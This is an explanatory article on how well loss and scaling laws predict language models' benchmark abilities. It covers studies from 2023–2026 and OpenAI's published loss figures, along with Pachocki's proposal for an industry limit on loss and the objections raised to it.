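For multiple-choice tests, many researchers use two steps. They first predict the loss on the correct answers from the computing power, then convert this loss into a score. Both relationships come from smaller models. For the second step they usually fit an S-shaped curve:

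accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (loss − m)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above b, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain. Small models often score close to b, which makes m hard to estimate. In this example with invented numbers, b is 25%, a is 70% and k is 10.

| Loss on the correct answers | Accuracy if m = 0.8 | Accuracy if m = 0.7 |
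|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| 1.1 | 28.3% | 26.3% |
| 0.7 | 76.2% | 60.0% |

On a test of 500 questions, chance typically moves a score by about two points. A developer whose models had losses of 1.1 and above could therefore hardly tell the two curves apart, even though their predictions for the larger model differ by 16 points. The forecast would be uncertain even if the developer knew the larger model's loss exactly.

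The method can still work well. Meta used it to predict Llama 3.1 405B's score on a set of school science questions, based on smaller models trained with roughly a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was only slightly too low. But to fit the second step, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which were large enough to score well above chance.

Rylan Schaeffer had argued in 2023 that emergent abilities were a mirage. In 2024 he and a larger group of colleagues examined five families of models on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They explained that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the text of the right option a probability of 0.02 and the likeliest wrong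 one 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but still gets the question wrong.

To predict a score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of a few particular wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer and his colleagues followed the calculation from the raw probability of the right answer to the final score, and found that each step weakened the relationship with computing power. HumanEval avoids this difficulty because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what other programs the model might have written.

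### Eighteen tasks out of 46

In a 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues examined how often test scores follow a simple trend, using results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On each of the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too widely to show a clear line, or had no trend.

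The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers need a common validation text that none of the models trained on. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, the filtered web pages that Google collected for T5, and others on a mixture called RedPajama. Lourie and colleagues compared these models on CoQA, the test of questions about a passage. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when the loss was measured on web pages, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code.

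One likely reason is that Google's filter for C4 removed every page containing a curly bracket, which is common in code. A model trained on C4 would have a high loss on code, even if it handled ordinary passages well. A single loss figure therefore partly measures how closely the validation text resembles the training text.

Results for the same task also differed between research groups. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Gadre and colleagues, who offered fewer answer choices, found that scores did not move consistently in one direction, while another group found a clean trend. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

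The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tests, so it is not an estimate for all abilities. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better measurement might make more tasks predictable. A flat line may only mean that all the models were too small for the task, but a forecaster can't tell from it whether the score will ever rise.

### Models with the same loss

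Converting a loss into a score is unreliable, but several groups have found that two models with the same loss usually have similar scores. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments. They rely on Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that it holds across differences in model size, training settings, network design and even tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), if the models trained on the same data.

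By the DeepMind scaling formula, for example, a model a quarter of Gopher's size would reach Gopher's loss after about 480 billion tokens, using 40% as much computing power. If the finding holds, the two models would have much the same abilities, so people could roughly predict the smaller model's abilities from tests of Gopher.

The finding is less useful for a model that reaches a lower loss than any before it, since there is no earlier model at that loss to compare it with. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities at a given loss can be hard to predict. They assume the correspondence between loss and abilities holds and use it to choose between network designs, which requires knowing only that a lower loss is better.

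Loss does not always predict how well a model does on later tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with nearly identical losses had substantially different results. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a model that predicts prose slightly better and one that predicts proofs much better can have the same loss but very different scores on a mathematics exam.

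### Methods from 2026

Patel and colleagues tried to get more information from a model by showing it a finished solution. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still give a high probability to each important step once it has read the previous steps. They recorded ten quantities at each token, such as whether the solution's next token was among the five the model rated most likely. They averaged each quantity in eight ways, one of which gave more weight to rare words, and combined the resulting 80 measurements into a single score.

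They tested the method on six difficult benchmarks and 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the combination on four of the benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship, the combined score averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web pages. A combination of only three measurements reached 0.78.

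This comparison put loss at a disadvantage as a predictor, because the models had different training data and had all been through post-training, which can change how well a model predicts web pages. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues followed models during training and extrapolated the trend over an 18-fold increase in computing power. Their forecasts of accuracy had about half the error of those based on loss or computing power. But the method needs worked solutions to the task, so someone must first identify the ability and write examples of it.

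Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of fitting a formula. They trained it on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, it uses the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens to predict the scores for the rest of the run.

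Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave those curves the true future losses. It also did best on models unlike those it had learned from, including one with 12 billion parameters. It estimated its uncertainty fairly well, since a range meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

Hu and colleagues also trained a version that was given the average probability instead of the individual ones, and another that was given only the earlier scores. On eight of ten standard tests, the version with only the earlier scores was more accurate than the one with the average. Including the average therefore seems to have reduced accuracy overall, while the individual probabilities helped. This fits the idea that an ability can depend on a small group of tokens, whose improvement disappears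 in the average. But the network forecasts the later part of a training run from its beginning, which is easier than forecasting a model larger than any yet built.

A third method estimates how well a model can perform with a given amount of pretraining, once developers have done their best with post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of computing power, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, which they call a capability boundary. At 10²⁴ calculations, about 1.7 times as many as Chinchilla used, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

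They fitted the boundaries to models from one period and checked them on models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On MATH the boundary kept rising, so developers were getting better results from the same amount of pretraining. The test did not cover models that used more computing power than the earlier ones, and a few months is a short time to judge stability.

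Post-training also contributed more on some benchmarks than on others. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on tests that depend mainly on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast based on pretraining alone should therefore be more accurate for factual knowledge than for mathematics, where Steinhardt's forecasters had also made their largest error.

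### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep such figures secret. Pachocki argues that AI progresses mainly through training better compressors, or equivalently better predictors, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out abilities the predictor already has. Mahoney and Hutter had also connected compression with intelligence, but Pachocki could compare actual losses with what the models turned out to do.

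The figures are losses on OpenAI's internal code. The table's probability column shows each loss converted into the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
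| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in an internal message thread. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He considers a similar run of discoveries in pretraining itself plausible as early as 2027.

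Pachocki makes the first two of the three kinds of prediction a developer can make about a larger model. He expects the loss to keep falling and the models to become much more capable in general. He does not predict a particular ability at a particular loss, and people identified the abilities in the table after they had the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, replied that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the graph, and Pachocki's own account supports him.

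We also can't tell how much a further fall of 0.07 would mean because, as Pachocki says, nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but only 19% if it is 0.40. He expects smaller improvements to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the limit, which would make the earlier steps even harder to use as a guide.

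Because a model's abilities are uncertain, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a predictable loss makes it easier to justify paying for a model whose abilities nobody can list. Pachocki would use the same predictability to decide where to stop. He does not give a first limit. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal also does not specify who would check whether developers had met the safety condition.

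### Objections and replies

One of the main objections, which Pachocki mentions himself, is that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi (2026), finds this in OpenAI's own graph, where the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved a great deal. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

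OpenAI's spending on pretraining may partly explain the flat period. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than the model before it. The loss started to fall quickly again in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automated research. The flat period is therefore compatible with scaling laws, but it is strong evidence against using the loss alone to measure what a finished system can do.

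Some of the flatness might also come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a passage into 300 tokens and the new one into 270. A model with a loss of 0.91 per token on the old tokenizer has a total loss of 273 on the passage. An equally good model with the new tokenizer would have the same total but a loss of 1.01 per token, so it would look worse. If the new model were actually better by 0.10 per token, the graph would show no change. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes avoids the problem.

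Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has also suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

Measuring loss on internal code raises a further problem, because a company that adds more code to its training data will lower its loss on code even if its models get no better at anything else. Lourie and colleagues' comparison of web pages and code shows that this can reverse a ranking. The test set itself has not become easier or harder over time, because it is a fixed snapshot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki says he chose these figures because OpenAI relies on them most, and that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Losses on several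 kinds of text would show whether the fall in 2026 was general.

Mowshowitz also questions whether lower loss caused the mathematical results. Loss and ability have both improved over time, along with data, post-training and much else, so a handful of models isn't enough to establish this. The experiments on models with equal losses are better evidence for a causal connection because they hold the training data fixed, whereas OpenAI's models differed in both data and loss.

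Mathematically, too, a lower loss doesn't guarantee more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a paper from ten months before Pachocki's post, shows that a more confident model has to be correspondingly more accurate to get a better perplexity. Suppose two models choose between two next tokens. The first gives its choice a probability of 60% and is right 90% of the time, for a loss of 0.55. The second gives its choice 99.99% and is right 92% of the time, but its rare mistakes raise its loss to 0.74. Ranking by loss would pick the less accurate model. This matters less when one model is far better than the other, as in OpenAI's series, than when two models are close.

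Other researchers welcomed the figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, called perplexity a natural quantity to track and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Anthropic had not published its figures by the end of November. Mowshowitz thought securities rules might prevent it from doing so until mid-December, because it had recently sold shares to the public.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, responded that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use the test set. Suleyman said that comparisons with other companies would probably need loss measured per byte and different test sets. If Microsoft and OpenAI also released benchmark scores for the two base models, outsiders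 could check whether models with nearly the same loss have similar abilities even when different laboratories chose the training data.
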